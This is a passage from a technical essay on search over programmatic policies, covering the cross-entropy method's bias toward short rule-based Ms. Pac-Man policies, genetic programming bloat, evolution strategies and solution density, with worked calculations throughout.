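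### Learned and borrowed vocabularies

One response is to learn a better space to search. LEAPS, a 2021 system, did this for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. Karel's policies are short programs in a domain-specific language, a small programming language made for one kind of task. LEAPS trained a neural network to turn these programs into vectors and back, placing programs that behave similarly close together. It then used CEM to search the space of vectors (the latent space). *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) explains that placing similar programs close together was meant to make the search easier.

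The latent space turned out not to be needed. Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, ran a plain hill climber directly on the programs, replacing random parts of a program and keeping the best result. With up to a million program evaluations per run, it matched or beat two latent-space systems, LEAPS and its successor HPRL, on all ten tasks. In DoorKey, the robot has to pick up a marker to open a second room and then reach a goal there. The hill climber averaged 0.84 out of 1 on this task, while LEAPS and HPRL both scored 0.50, the reward for the first half. On Snake, the hill climber averaged 0.65, against 0.33 for HPRL and 0.23 for LEAPS.

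These systems differ in their search algorithms as well as their spaces, so Carvalho and colleagues also ran the same hill climber in both spaces from 10,000 random starts. It was more likely to get stuck at a poor solution in the latent space. Small changes preserved a policy's behaviour about equally well in the two spaces, and the latent space did contain policies that score above 0.5 on DoorKey, but the search failed to reach them. Besides a vocabulary that can express a good policy, there must also be a path of improving policies that leads to it.

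The program space also had human help. When the hill climber generated new code, it chose "move" for half of the actions and "put down a marker" for only a tenth, using the same probabilities LEAPS had used to generate its training programs.

Language models are another source of vocabulary. In *InnateCoder*, Moraes, Sadmine and colleagues (2025) used a language model to generate about a hundred programs per task, then cut them into fragments and kept one fragment for each distinct behaviour. A hill climber built policies by inserting these fragments into programs in 60% of its steps and randomly generated code in the other 40%. They tested the system on Karel and on MicroRTS, a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources and train units.

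The language model's complete programs played poorly, but fragments of them often made the search much faster. Using fragments from random programs worked worse in MicroRTS than using none, though it helped on two Karel tasks. This supports both sides of the argument about Ms. Pac-Man, because the knowledge in the vocabulary matters a great deal, as the objection holds, but a search still has to combine the fragments.

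Moraes and colleagues also varied the size of the vocabulary on one MicroRTS map. Performance was better with 5,000 fragments than with 300, 600 or 1,400. It stayed about the same with 7,000 and 30,000, even though specifying a particular fragment takes 2.6 more bits with 30,000 than with 5,000, which could have slowed the search. They conjecture that the share of useful fragments stayed roughly constant as the set grew.

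If so, the count of seven bits per rule overstates the difficulty whenever several rules would do equally well. Eight of the 42 hand-written rules in Ms. Pac-Man make the agent start fleeing the nearest ghost, under slightly different conditions. If any of them will do, choosing one takes 2.4 bits instead of 5.4, and doubling the rule base adds no bits if it also doubles the number of acceptable rules. A vocabulary is harder to search when a larger proportion of its entries are useless, which is presumably why random fragments did so badly in MicroRTS.

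In more recent systems, designers specify less of the vocabulary by hand. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) describes an evolutionary search in which a language model that also handles images writes the candidate policies. There is no fixed list of modules, and the model's general knowledge determines which policies are likely to come up. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) keeps a hand-made language but uses the same one for 14 games. The language consists of distances, directions, contacts and similar local relationships, much like the observations in Ms. Pac-Man, along with functions such as one that picks the direction where some quantity is largest. Sharing the language across games leaves less room for tailoring it to a single solution. However, a language model also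 drafts the overall structure of each policy, and exhaustive search fills in only the small pieces, so the draft can reintroduce some of the knowledge that the shared language leaves out.

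## How does the cross-entropy method come to favour short policies?

In the 2007 Ms. Pac-Man experiments, CEM started with long policies and ended with short ones. Each slot started with a 50% chance of holding a rule, so the first policies averaged 15 rules in the runs with 30 slots and 50 rules in the runs with 100. The best policies at the end had six and seven rules. Szita and Lőrincz attribute this shortening to an implicit bias, which comes from rules that never run, and an explicit bias, which comes from a small decay of the slot probabilities in every round. They do not calculate how strong either bias is. The figures below for decay, chance and discovery are calculations from their published settings, not results they reported.

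### Rules that never run

As Szita and Lőrincz point out, unused rules don't affect the score unless they get in the way of a useful one. They reason that this biases the effective length towards short policies, but it does not make policies shorter over time. CEM picks the elite by score alone, so if a slot's contents never affect the score, the elite samples fill it as often as the other policies do, apart from luck. If the probability of filling such a slot starts at 0.5, its expected value is still 0.5 after 50 rounds, and policies that start with an average of fifteen idle rules would still be expected to have fifteen.

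Idle rules make a policy's effective length shorter than its nominal length from the first draw. Six of the 42 hand-written rules have a condition that is always true. If the program stops at the first rule whose condition holds, nothing below such a rule can run. In an average first-round policy of 15 rules, only about six are at or above the first always-true rule. Szita and Lőrincz note in a footnote to the 2006 paper that long policies in which every rule applies exist, but that random sampling has only a tiny chance of finding one. Both points concern the representation, so guess-and-check would benefit from them as much as CEM. They also depend on how the program treats a rule whose module is already on. If it skips such rules, as the 2011 account by Matuz and Lőrincz suggests, an always-true rule blocks much less.

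By contrast, rules that block useful ones lower the score. For example, if "always keep going in the same direction" sits above the rule for fleeing, it prevents that rule from running. Policies with this arrangement lose lives early and seldom reach the elite. If filling a slot makes a policy a third less likely to reach the elite, about 20 of the 50 elite samples in the first round will have that slot filled, instead of 25. The update then lowers the probability of filling the slot from 0.5 to 0.44, which is six times the drop that the decay causes in one round.

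This pressure does not always shorten the policy. CEM can also make a slot less harmful by changing which rule the slot usually holds. As harmful rules become rarer in the slot, filling it does less damage on average, and the pressure to empty it weakens. Removing a rule that blocks others can even increase the effective length, because several rules may then run in place of one. Selection by score therefore removes harmful rules but does not necessarily favour simple behaviour.

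### The decay

The explicit bias does favour empty slots as such. After each update, the program multiplies every slot's probability by 0.98. If p is the current probability and e is the fraction of elite samples that fill the slot, the new probability is

0.98 × (0.6e + 0.4p).

For a neutral slot, e equals p on average, so the expected probability falls by 2% per round. It halves in about 34 rounds and drops from 0.5 to 0.18 in 50. If every elite sample fills the slot, e is 1 and the probability levels off at about 0.97, where p = 0.588 + 0.392p. The probability stays constant when e = 1.034p, so it falls unless the elite samples fill the slot at least about 3.4% more often than the policies in general do.

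At p = 0.5, this lead gives an average of 25.9 elite samples out of 50 instead of 25. Chance alone typically shifts the count by about 3.5 each round, so a slightly beneficial rule can become less frequent for several rounds in a row and still survive in the long run.

The same formula shows how the choice of decay factor matters:

| Decay factor | Neutral slot after 50 rounds | Highest level a slot can hold | Lead needed to hold steady |
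|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no decay) | 0.50 | 1.00 | none |
| 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 1.7% |
| 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 3.4% |
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 8.8% |

Szita and Lőrincz found that a stronger decay removed useful rules too often. This fits the last column, where a rule needs more than twice the lead to survive at 0.95 that it needs at 0.98. They also saw surplus rules under a weaker decay, which fits too, since a factor of 0.99 would leave about nine of 30 neutral slots filled, compared with five or six at 0.98.

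Szita and Lőrincz remarked that these surplus rules did not affect performance, which weakens the argument that the search succeeds because it favours short policies. The decay is the only part of the method that pushes directly towards fewer rules, and reducing it apparently did not hurt performance. However, they do not say that they removed the decay altogether. A run with weaker decay might also have taken more rounds to reach the same score, and the delay would not show in the published results.

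The decay does not fully explain the final lengths either. If all 100 slots in the random-rule experiment had been neutral, about 18 would still have held a rule after 50 rounds. The best policy had seven rules. It was the best of only ten policies, but the gap suggests that selection by score also emptied slots, probably because a random rule does more harm than good on average.

The 2006 runs lasted 300 rounds, long enough for the decay to reduce a neutral slot's probability of being filled to about 0.001. Practically none of 30 neutral slots would have stayed filled, yet the learned policies kept 8.0 hand-written rules on average, so most of those rules must have helped during training. In the 2006 paper, Szita and Lőrincz write that the decay "slightly biased" the search towards shorter policies, but also that it soon wipes out indifferent rules. The second description fits better, because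 a 2% loss per round makes the removal of a useless rule nearly certain over 300 rounds.

The decay also reduces duplication. If two slots hold the same vital rule and one is filled 97% of the time, the other makes a difference in only 3% of policies, which is not quite enough to offset the decay. The decay does less harm to a long policy in which every rule is useful. If each slot is at the 0.97 ceiling, about 82% of draws contain all the rules of a six-rule policy, and about 51% contain all the rules of a twenty-rule one. With 1,000 draws per round, CEM would still draw the complete twenty-rule policy hundreds of times.

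### Settling by chance

Without decay, a neutral slot's expected probability stays the same, but its actual probability changes by chance. One round's elite may happen to fill the slot 29 times out of 50, and the next round starts from the higher value. Biologists call the corresponding process in populations genetic drift. In *Sharp Bounds for Genetic Drift in EDAs*, Doerr and Zheng (2019) analysed this drift in several estimation-of-distribution algorithms (EDAs, the family that includes CEM) that learn a probability for each on/off variable. One of these algorithms has the same update as CEM with a constant smoothing parameter.

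If n is the number of elite samples, the next probability of a neutral slot has mean p and variance α²p(1 − p)/n. The product p(1 − p) measures how undecided the slot is, from 0.25 at p = 0.5 down to 0 when the slot is always empty or always full. Since the mean stays at p, the expected value of p² rises by exactly the variance, and the expected value of p(1 − p) falls by the same amount. In each round, it therefore shrinks by the factor

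1 − α²/n.

With α = 0.6 and 50 elite samples, the factor is 0.9928, and p(1 − p) takes about 96 rounds to halve. The 2006 search through hand-written rules had only 15 elite samples, so its factor was 0.976 and its half-life was 29 rounds. Over its 300 rounds, chance alone would have settled almost every neutral slot. Doerr and Zheng proved that the expected time until drift fixes a neutral variable grows in proportion to n/α², so doubling the number of elite samples doubles the time and halving α quadruples it.

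Drift alone eventually leaves each neutral slot either always full or always empty, but it does not favour shorter policies. *General Univariate Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (2022) explains that the distribution of a neutral variable's probability stays symmetric around one half, so the variable is as likely to end up always on as always off. Without decay, about 15 of 30 neutral slots would end up filled, each with an arbitrary rule. The decay breaks this symmetry because a neutral slot whose probability has drifted up to 0.97 keeps losing 2% per round on average and cannot stay full, while a slot that has reached 0 stays empty.

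Szita and Lőrincz report that 50 rounds were enough to bring every probability close to 0 or 1. Drift and decay alone would be too slow to do this, since after 50 rounds they would leave the average p(1 − p) of a neutral slot at about 0.12, roughly half its starting value. Most slots were therefore probably not neutral for the whole run, and differences in score must have pushed their probabilities up or down. This is compatible with the remark about harmless superfluous rules. Selection removes harmful rules in the early rounds, so most of the rules that remain under a weak decay are harmless.

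Doerr and Zheng recommend an elite large enough that variables that don't affect the score stay in the middle range. With at least 3,700 elite samples, their bound guarantees with 90% probability that 30 neutral slots all stay between 1/4 and 3/4 for 50 rounds. At an elite fraction of 5%, that would take 74,000 policies per round instead of 1,000. The bound is conservative, so a smaller elite might be enough, but 50 elite samples are clearly too few to rule out decisions by luck.

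### How six rules come together

A policy with six good rules is useful only if the search draws those rules in the first place. In the hand-written experiment, 30 slots were divided equally among three priorities, so a given rule can go into any of ten slots at the right priority. Each of them holds it with probability 1/2 × 1/42 = 1/84. The chance that at least one of the ten does is

1 − (83/84)¹⁰ ≈ 0.11.

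The chance of drawing several given rules together is roughly the product of their separate chances:

| Given rules that must appear together | Share of first-round policies | Expected number in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 113 |
| 2 | 1.3% | 13 |
| 3 | 0.14% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1 in 6,200 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 1 in 480,000 | 0.002 |

(This ignores the order of rules within a priority. One of the rules in the best six-rule policy appears twice in the list of 42, which nearly doubles the odds for that set.)

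If guess-and-check drew 50,000 policies, as many as a whole run uses, it would have about a 10% chance of drawing a given set of six rules at least once. There are about 3.8 billion ways to choose six of the 42 rules and give each a priority, even ignoring their order. The chance is still as high as 10% because the policies drawn are long. A policy of 15 rules contains 5,005 different sets of six, and if the other nine rules do no harm, one trial effectively tests all of these sets at once.

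A start that favoured short policies would lose this advantage. If each slot began with a 10% chance of holding a rule, the average draw would have three rules, and the given set of six would appear only once in about six billion policies, about 12,000 times less often. The method instead begins with long policies, whose harmless surplus rules help the search in its early rounds, and trims them later.

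CEM improves on these odds if each of the six rules raises the score separately. Suppose each rule triples a policy's chance of reaching the elite, whichever other rules are present. Each rule then appears in about 28% of elite samples, compared with 11% of all policies. After smoothing and decay, it appears in about 20% of policies in the second round and 31% in the third. The share of policies with all six rules rises from one in 480,000 to one in 17,000 in the second round and one in 1,200 in the third. The third round's 1,000 policies therefore have a good chance of including one with all six, even if no earlier policy had them all.

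The best Ms. Pac-Man policy could have formed in much this way. Two of its rules, heading for a power dot and then chasing the blue ghosts, averaged about 6,000 points alone when Szita and Lőrincz allowed only one module at a time. A given pair of rules appears about 13 times in the first 1,000 policies, so CEM can select it. Rules for fleeing at the right moment or collecting leftover dots can then add to the score. The zigzag next to a power dot, which Matuz and Lőrincz observed in their version, also needs only two rules. One of them is the rule listed twice in the 2007 rule set, so with that set the pair would appear about 24 times in the first round.

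### Rules that pay only together

Now suppose that six rules raise the score only as a complete set. Policies with only some of them reach the elite no more often than policies with none, so selection doesn't make any of the six more common, while the decay makes all of them rarer. The decay lowers the chance of drawing the complete set at least once in 50 rounds from about 10% to about 2%, so CEM does slightly worse than guessing.

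Drawing the set once would hardly help. It would be one of 50 elite samples, and the other 49 would fill the same slots with whatever rules they had drawn. CEM records how often each slot holds each rule, but not which rules occurred together. After the update, the odds of drawing the complete set again would improve only from one in 480,000 to about one in 320,000. Szita and Lőrincz took their policies from the final probabilities, rather than saving the best policy found during the search.

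The number of rules in the policy therefore matters less than the size of the largest group of rules that raises the score only when all of them are present. With 1,000 draws per round, CEM will probably draw a given pair many times and a given group of three once or twice, but a given group of four only about once in six rounds, even without the decay. It could easily find a twenty-rule policy whose rules each help a little before it finds a four-rule policy whose rules are useless without each other, even though the four-rule policy is much simpler by description length. If several different groups would work equally well, the odds of drawing one of them are correspondingly higher.

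Some rules may also become useful only after others are in place. A rule that stops Ms. Pac-Man from fleeing has no effect until another rule makes her flee. Until then it is neutral, so it is subject to decay and drift. The decay is slow, and over 20 rounds it would lower the share of policies containing the rule from 11% to about 8% on average. The risk of losing rules is greater when a long chain of them has to be acquired one by one, because drift has more time to remove the later ones.

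Doerr and Zheng discuss a test function called DeceptiveLeadingBlocks, in which many variables have no influence for a long time because earlier ones are not yet right. Per Kristian Lehre and Phan Trung Hai Nguyen had shown that when the elite is small relative to the number of variables, the number of trials that CEM's close relative without smoothing needs on this function grows exponentially with the size of the elite. Doerr and Zheng argue that drift is the likely reason, since many variables will have reached 0 or 1 before they begin to matter.

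### Guarantees and premature convergence

The theorems on CEM's convergence do not remove this danger. Szita and Lőrincz cite Margolin's *On the Convergence of the Cross-Entropy Method* (2005), which proves that some modifications of the method converge as the number of rounds goes to infinity. *Convergence Properties of the Cross-Entropy Method for Discrete Optimization* (Costa, Jones and Kroese, 2007) shows that a popular version converges and finds an optimal solution with probability arbitrarily close to 1. It also gives conditions under which the method eventually generates an optimal solution with probability exactly 1.

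Convergence here can mean only that the distribution settles on a single candidate. As Doerr and Zheng describe the 2007 result, with constant smoothing that candidate is random, so it need not be the best one. A calculation for one slot shows why more rounds may not help. Without decay, if a slot has been empty in every elite sample for ten rounds, the probability of filling it is about 0.00005, and this falls by another 60% in every round in which no policy fills it. Even if CEM runs forever, the expected number of times it will fill the slot again is only 0.09, and there is a 92% chance that it will never fill it again. A smaller α reduces this risk but slows learning.

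The number of draws per round matters as well, because CEM can fail if it draws too few candidates, even with partial successes to guide it. *Stochastic Runtime Analysis of a Cross-Entropy Algorithm for Traveling Salesman Problems* (Wu, Möhring and Lai, 2016) studies a variant of CEM on the problem of finding the shortest round trip through n cities. In its simplest class of problems, there is one best tour, and every additional edge shared with it makes a tour shorter. If the number of draws per round grows faster than the logarithm of n, the variant almost certainly finds the best tour in polynomial time. If the number grows only in proportion to the logarithm, the variant can be almost certain to take exponential time.

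Wu and colleagues also considered cities on a grid. If all n cities are corners of a convex polygon, the best tour follows the polygon's outline. If k of them lie inside the polygon, the upper bound on runtime for one version of the algorithm includes a term that grows as n³ᵏ. This is a rare case in which a runtime result for CEM gets worse as the solution departs from a simple pattern, though the search might be faster in practice than the bound suggests. Simplicity here depends on the geometry of the problem, not the number of components in the solution, since every tour has n edges.

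Their variant keeps every sampling probability between a lower and an upper limit, so that no option disappears permanently. Earlier work they cite found that such limits can make CEM more efficient even when scores are very uneven across the search space. In Ms. Pac-Man, a lower limit on the slot probabilities would let an abandoned slot return when its rule became useful.

For policies with continuous parameters, adding noise serves the same purpose. Szita and Lőrincz used it in *Learning Tetris Using the Noisy Cross-Entropy Method* (2006). Their controller rated placements of the current piece by a weighted sum of features of the resulting board, and CEM searched for good weights by drawing each from a bell curve. In every round, the noise increased the refitted curve's variance, making the curve wider.

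A search over a single weight shows why CEM can need added noise. Suppose the score rises steadily as the weight increases, and CEM keeps the best 10% of its draws without smoothing. In each round, the average moves up by about 1.75 standard deviations, but the standard deviation shrinks to 41% of its previous value. The steps shrink so quickly that they add up to only about three of the original standard deviations. If the best weight is five original standard deviations from the starting average, CEM stops short of it, even though every step improved the score. Adding the original variance back in every round would keep the search moving by about 1.9 original standard deviations per round. That much noise would also keep the search from settling near the best weight, so it makes sense to reduce it over time.

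*Improvements on Learning Tetris with Cross Entropy*, a later paper on the same kind of controller, discusses the influence of the noise and reports a controller that, with probability 0.95, clears at least 910,000 (±5%) lines per game. It also reports experiments with different sets of board features, so this score does not measure the benefit of noise alone.

Szita and Lőrincz recommend noise when the solution is complex, but in a rule-based policy noise would work against the decay. If every slot had at least a 0.05 probability of being used, 24 unused slots would add about one rule to the average draw, and the decay could not remove it.

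## Do other population-based optimisers favour simple solutions?

Only some do. Genetic programming, which breeds new programs from old ones, tends to make programs longer even when the extra code doesn't improve the score. Evolution strategies favour solutions that still work when noise disturbs them, which are not necessarily simple. Even among versions of CEM, the pressure towards short policies depends on how the update treats rules that never run.

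### CERRLA, the nearest relative

CERRLA (Cross-Entropy Relational Reinforcement Learning Agent) began as an extension of Szita and Lőrincz's work on Ms. Pac-Man. *Using the Online Cross-Entropy Method to Learn Relational Policies* (Sarjant, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2011) tested it on Ms. Pac-Man and a clone of Super Mario Bros. *Policy Search Based Relational Reinforcement Learning using the Cross-Entropy Method* (Sarjant, 2013) revised it and added the board game Carcassonne as a test. CERRLA generates its own rules about objects, such as "if X is an edible ghost, move towards X". It starts with the most general rule for each action. When a rule becomes common among the elite samples, CERRLA creates more specific versions of it, for instance by adding a condition or narrowing a range of distances.

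Szita and Lőrincz's original update counted a slot as filled whenever an elite policy had a rule in it. CERRLA's update counts a rule only if it produced an action during the policy's three test games, so a rule that never runs counts as absent. With α = 0.6, a typical value, such a rule's slot would lose about 45% of its probability over one population of policies, whereas the decay that Szita and Lőrincz used takes 2% per round. Sarjant and colleagues write that their update results in "minimally sized policies containing only useful rules".

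This shortens policies without making their behaviour simpler, since deleting a rule that never ran changes nothing in the games already played. It can also delete useful rules. If a situation comes up in one game out of ten, a rule for it will run in only 27% of the policies that contain it, because each policy plays only three games. Sarjant saw this problem in Blocks World, a standard test in which the agent rearranges stacks of blocks. Putting one named block on top of another requires up to three rules, but some starting positions require fewer, and the probabilities of the unused rules then fall. When training continued to 20,000 games, well past the usual stopping point, the average score of the best policies fell from 1.00 to 0.98, which Sarjant attributes to this loss of rules.

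The printed example policies are fairly short, but the scores are mixed:

| Task | Rules in the example policy | Average score of best policies | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, one level | 4 | 7,137 | 6,382 (random rules) and 8,186 (hand-written rules) in 2007 |
| Mario, easier levels | 6 | 6,683 | 6,951 for an agent that always runs and jumps forward |
| Mario, harder levels | 10 | 3,142 | 3,049 for the same agent |
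| Carcassonne, one player | 10 | 146 | 200 for an existing Carcassonne program |

Reaching the Ms. Pac-Man score took 10,000 training games, compared with 150,000 in 2007, but the two studies used different clones of the game. For example, Sarjant and colleagues list 242 dots in the first level, while the 2007 clone had 174. The 2011 version of CERRLA averaged only about 3,800 points, so changes to the method clearly mattered too.

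When Ms. Pac-Man had a single life, CERRLA produced a two-rule policy that chases edible ghosts and otherwise heads for power dots. In 2007, CEM had returned nearly the same policy when only one module could act. This strategy seems easy to find in Ms. Pac-Man, even for searches with quite different sets of rules.

The Mario result is some evidence against the claim that compact solutions are found quickly if they exist. Running and jumping forward is a very simple strategy, yet CERRLA's policies still scored slightly lower than it after 50,000 games on the easier levels. The strategy may be less compact in CERRLA's language, where every action refers to an object. Sarjant also mentions the large number of candidate rules and the limited training time as possible reasons for the lower scores.

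Blocks World gives the claim better support. CERRLA needed about 10,700 training games with ten blocks and 10,000 with a hundred, although the number of possible states rose from 59 million to more than 10¹⁶³. The same three rules work for any number of blocks, and CERRLA searches through rules, not states. However, several methods that learn value functions reached similar scores after about 2,500 games, though usually with fewer blocks. When trained with only three blocks, CERRLA sometimes returned a two-rule policy that is optimal for three blocks but not in larger worlds. Policies from this training scored an average of 0.97 with three blocks and 0.73 with ten.

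Sarjant credits "CEM's bias towards compact policies", together with simplified rules, for the effective and readable results. His closest test of this was a Blocks World experiment without the simplifier, which removes redundant conditions from rules. Without it, the best policies averaged 0.91 instead of 0.98, and the number of candidate rules reached 1,144 instead of 321. But both versions used the same CEM update, so the experiment shows that removing different ways of writing the same rule helps. Isolating the update's bias would require comparing CERRLA with a version that counts unused rules as present.

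### Why evolved programs grow

Sarjant notes that two genetic algorithms for similar tasks, Grey and Gapi, can return policies with useless rules and conditions. He gives no counts, but researchers have studied this problem extensively in genetic programming. A genetic programming system usually represents programs as trees. It selects better-scoring programs as parents and creates offspring by crossover, replacing a branch of one parent with a branch of another. Over many generations, the programs often grow without a matching gain in score, which is called bloat.

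In *Fitness Causes Bloat*, William Langdon and Riccardo Poli (1997) studied programs that guide an artificial ant along a broken trail of food. They compared runs with and without selection by score and found that selection caused the programs to grow longer. They argue that improvements become rare after a while, so most successful offspring only match their parents' scores. There are usually many more long programs than short ones with a given behaviour. If each piece of code that does nothing can take ten forms, a program has at least ten versions with one such piece and a hundred with two. A search that moves at random among equally good programs therefore tends to drift towards longer ones.

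Idle code also protects a program's working code from crossover. Suppose a program has ten active instructions, crossover hits one instruction at random, and any hit on active code ruins the offspring. With no idle code, every offspring fails. With ten idle instructions, half of them work, and with 90, 90% do. The longer programs don't score higher, but more of their offspring survive. Peter Nordin and Wolfgang Banzhaf made a similar argument in 1995.

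Poli, Langdon and Stephen Dignum later described a third cause. Crossover leaves the average length roughly unchanged but produces many very short programs. Most are too short to solve the task, so selection discards them and the average length rises.

All three explanations are compatible with a simple formula. If programs become parents in proportion to their scores and crossover does not change the average length, the expected change in average length per generation is

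Cov(length, score) / average score,

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when longer programs tend to score higher. The usual remedy, parsimony pressure, subtracts a penalty c × length from each score. Poli and Nicholas McPhee showed in 2008 that setting c to Cov(length, score) / Var(length) makes the expected growth zero.

The penalty can also remove useful code. Take three programs with lengths of 10, 20 and 30 and scores of 4, 5 and 6. The formula gives c = 0.1, which reduces all three scores to 3. Selection then no longer favours the longest program, even if its extra code was the reason it scored highest. A milder remedy is to compare lengths only when two programs have the same score.

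### Idle rules in CEM and idle code in genetic programming

CEM does not give idle rules this protection. It draws every slot separately for each new policy, so an idle rule in one slot does not change the chance that another slot holds a useful rule. The number of slots is also fixed, which limits growth.

The larger number of long policies also matters less because the designers gave CEM a separate probability of filling each slot, and it samples a rule only if the slot is to be filled. The first policies with 30 slots therefore averaged only 15 rules. If "empty" had been one more option alongside the 42 rules, all equally likely, the average would have been 29, and the search would have started with a strong tendency towards long policies.

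Backup copies of a rule are an exception. If one slot holds a vital rule in 60% of policies, a second slot that also holds it in 60% raises the share of policies with the rule to 84%. CEM then favours the rule in both slots, although a finished policy would need only one copy. The second copy helps less as the first slot becomes more certain to hold the rule.

### Evolution strategies and tolerance of noise

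Evolution strategies (ES) usually adjust a fixed list of numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, so their solutions cannot gain protection by growing longer. In each round, ES makes many copies of the current parameters θ (theta), adds random noise to each copy, and moves θ towards the better-scoring copies. In its basic form, this follows the slope of a smoothed objective,

J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)],

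where F is the score, ε is noise from a standard bell curve and σ sets the size of the noise. J is the average score of the noisy copies, so a high score at θ itself is worth little if most nearby parameters score badly.

Suppose a policy with one parameter scores 10 if the parameter is within 0.1 of zero, 6 if it is between 1 and 5, and 0 elsewhere. With σ = 1, J is about 1.7 at zero and 5.7 at 3, and it rises almost all the way between them. An ES that starts at zero will therefore leave the higher but narrower peak. With σ = 0.05, J is about 9.5 at zero, and the ES would stay.

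Unlike ES, CEM can settle on the narrow peak from the same start. If it draws 1,000 candidates from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, about 80 land on that peak. The 50 elite candidates used to refit the curve therefore all come from the peak, and the curve shrinks around zero. Failures surrounding a peak are less likely to push CEM away from it because CEM uses only the best few candidates, while ES averages over all of them.

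Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this property of ES in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*. They trained neural networks to make a simulated humanoid walk, then added noise to the trained weights. The noise impaired the networks trained with ES much less than those trained with a policy-gradient method, which uses the rewards of individual actions to estimate how to change the weights.

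A policy that tolerates noise may still need a long description. For example, a policy might have 1,000 weights, each of which chooses between two actions in one situation by its sign. If the right choices follow no pattern, specifying them takes 1,000 bits. But if every weight is either 5 or −5, noise with σ = 1 will flip a given choice only about once in 3.5 million draws. Dividing all the weights by ten would leave the choices and their description unchanged, but the same noise would then flip each choice 31% of the time. A policy with a short description can also be sensitive to noise, for example if it works only when a parameter equals one half to four decimal places.

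If we describe a policy by writing down each parameter only as precisely as necessary, a policy that tolerates changes to its parameters has a short description. A parameter that may lie anywhere in a particular quarter of its range takes two bits, and one that must lie in a particular sixty-fourth takes six. A parameter with no effect takes none. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber used this connection in *Flat Minima* (1997) to argue for neural networks whose weights can vary without much harm. But in genetic programming, extra code can make a program more tolerant of crossover, so selection for tolerance can make programs longer.

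### When simple candidates lead only at first

The balance between simple and complex candidates can also change during a run. Rappeport and Nitzan (2025), in *Fitness and Overfitness*, modelled a population in which each member is a function that turns an environmental cue into a response. Its fitness is higher the closer its response comes to that of a target function, apart from some noise. In every generation, a member's share of the population is multiplied by its fitness, and the shares are then rescaled to add up to one. (Bayes' rule updates the probabilities of competing hypotheses in the same way.)

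In the main simulations, the functions are 3 × 3 matrices, and their complexity is the number of entries not fixed at zero. Each complexity class starts with 2,000 members whose free entries are random. There is no penalty for complexity. There is also no mutation, so selection only changes the shares of functions present from the start.

Simple classes grow fastest at first because their average fitness is higher. If the target's value for a matrix entry is a, leaving that entry at zero gives a squared error of a², while drawing it from a standard normal distribution, as Rappeport and Nitzan did, gives an average of a² + 1. Adding a random entry therefore increases the error on average, even where the target's entry is nonzero. But fitness varies more within complex classes, so selection raises their average fitness faster.

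A small example shows the reversal. Suppose every member of a simple class has a fitness of 0.8, while 1% of a complex class has a fitness of 0.95 and the rest has 0.7. If both classes start at the same size, the simple one grows to about 79% of the population after 14 generations. By then, the fittest members make up 42% of the complex class, and that class's average fitness has passed 0.8. The complex class becomes the larger one after 27 generations.

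The class that eventually dominates typically has the same complexity as the target, even though the most complex class tends to contain the fittest member in any one generation. That member often fits only the current cue and noise and does worse in the next generation, an effect Rappeport and Nitzan call "overfitness". When neural networks replaced matrices, the match was looser, but more complex targets still led to more complex winners.

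The model suggests that stopping early can favour simple solutions even when better complex ones are available. This depends on how the answer is selected. A random member of the early population will probably be simple, but the top scorer of a single generation will probably be complex. Szita and Lőrincz took their policies from the final probabilities, which is closer to picking a typical member.

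Their search nevertheless moved in the opposite direction, because it started with mostly long policies, while the model gives every complexity class an equal share. The model also has all its candidates from the start, so it can explain which of them spread first but not how quickly a search would find them.

Changing the target restarts the early phase, because each class must again build up the share of its best members. When Rappeport and Nitzan changed the target often enough, simple classes stayed ahead, and the winning class was less complex than the target. They also tested introducing a group with the right complexity as 1% of the population. This group usually took over when the target stayed the same, but when it changed rapidly, complex newcomers failed to take hold, while simple ones could still spread.

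## Why can a simple solution be found in few random trials?

A random search can find a simple solution quickly when only a small part of the code has to be right. The rest can take any value, so many codes produce the same behaviour and the search has to find only one of them. The argument does not assume that the search learns from earlier trials, for example through elite samples, so it applies even to guess-and-check.

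### Counting the bits that matter

Suppose a policy is a string of n bits, of which k determine what the agent does and the other n − k have no effect. Of the 2ⁿ possible strings, 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ have the right values in the k places that matter. The solution density is therefore 2⁻ᵏ, and guess-and-check needs 2ᵏ trials on average. This average does not depend on n, so with k = 12 it is 4,096 trials whether the string has 20 bits or 20 million. With k = 30, it is about 1.07 billion. At a thousand trials per second, the first search takes about four seconds and the second about 12 days.

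The bits that matter can vary from string to string. An appendix to *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) describes a language in which a program reads each string only up to the first end marker. If a description takes 12 bits, including its marker, one random string in 4,096 starts with it. So although all strings are equally likely, a short description comes up far more often than a long one.

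The six-rule Ms. Pac-Man policy has similar freedom. Specifying it takes about 42 bits, but its odds in the first round are one in 480,000, which corresponds to only 19 bits.

Densities also add up, so a task with a thousand different 30-bit solutions is about as easy for guess-and-check as a task with a single 20-bit solution.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The number k depends on the language used to write the policy. Kolmogorov complexity reduces this dependence by allowing any program as a description. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal computer print x. A universal computer can run any program, given a suitable interpreter. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a short loop prints them. A typical string of two million coin flips has a complexity of about two million bits, because no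 program that prints it is much shorter than the string.

Changing the universal computer changes K(x) by at most a constant that is the same for every x. The constant is roughly the length of an interpreter that lets one computer run programs written for the other. A constant of 1,000 bits is negligible for an object with a complexity of a billion bits, but not for a policy with a complexity of 12 bits.

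No general method can compute K(x). To find the shortest program that outputs x, one would have to try every shorter program, and some of those never stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can always determine whether another program will stop. In practice, researchers estimate complexity with compression programs. Good compression shows that x has a short description, but a compression program can miss a short description that exists.

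### Levin's universal search

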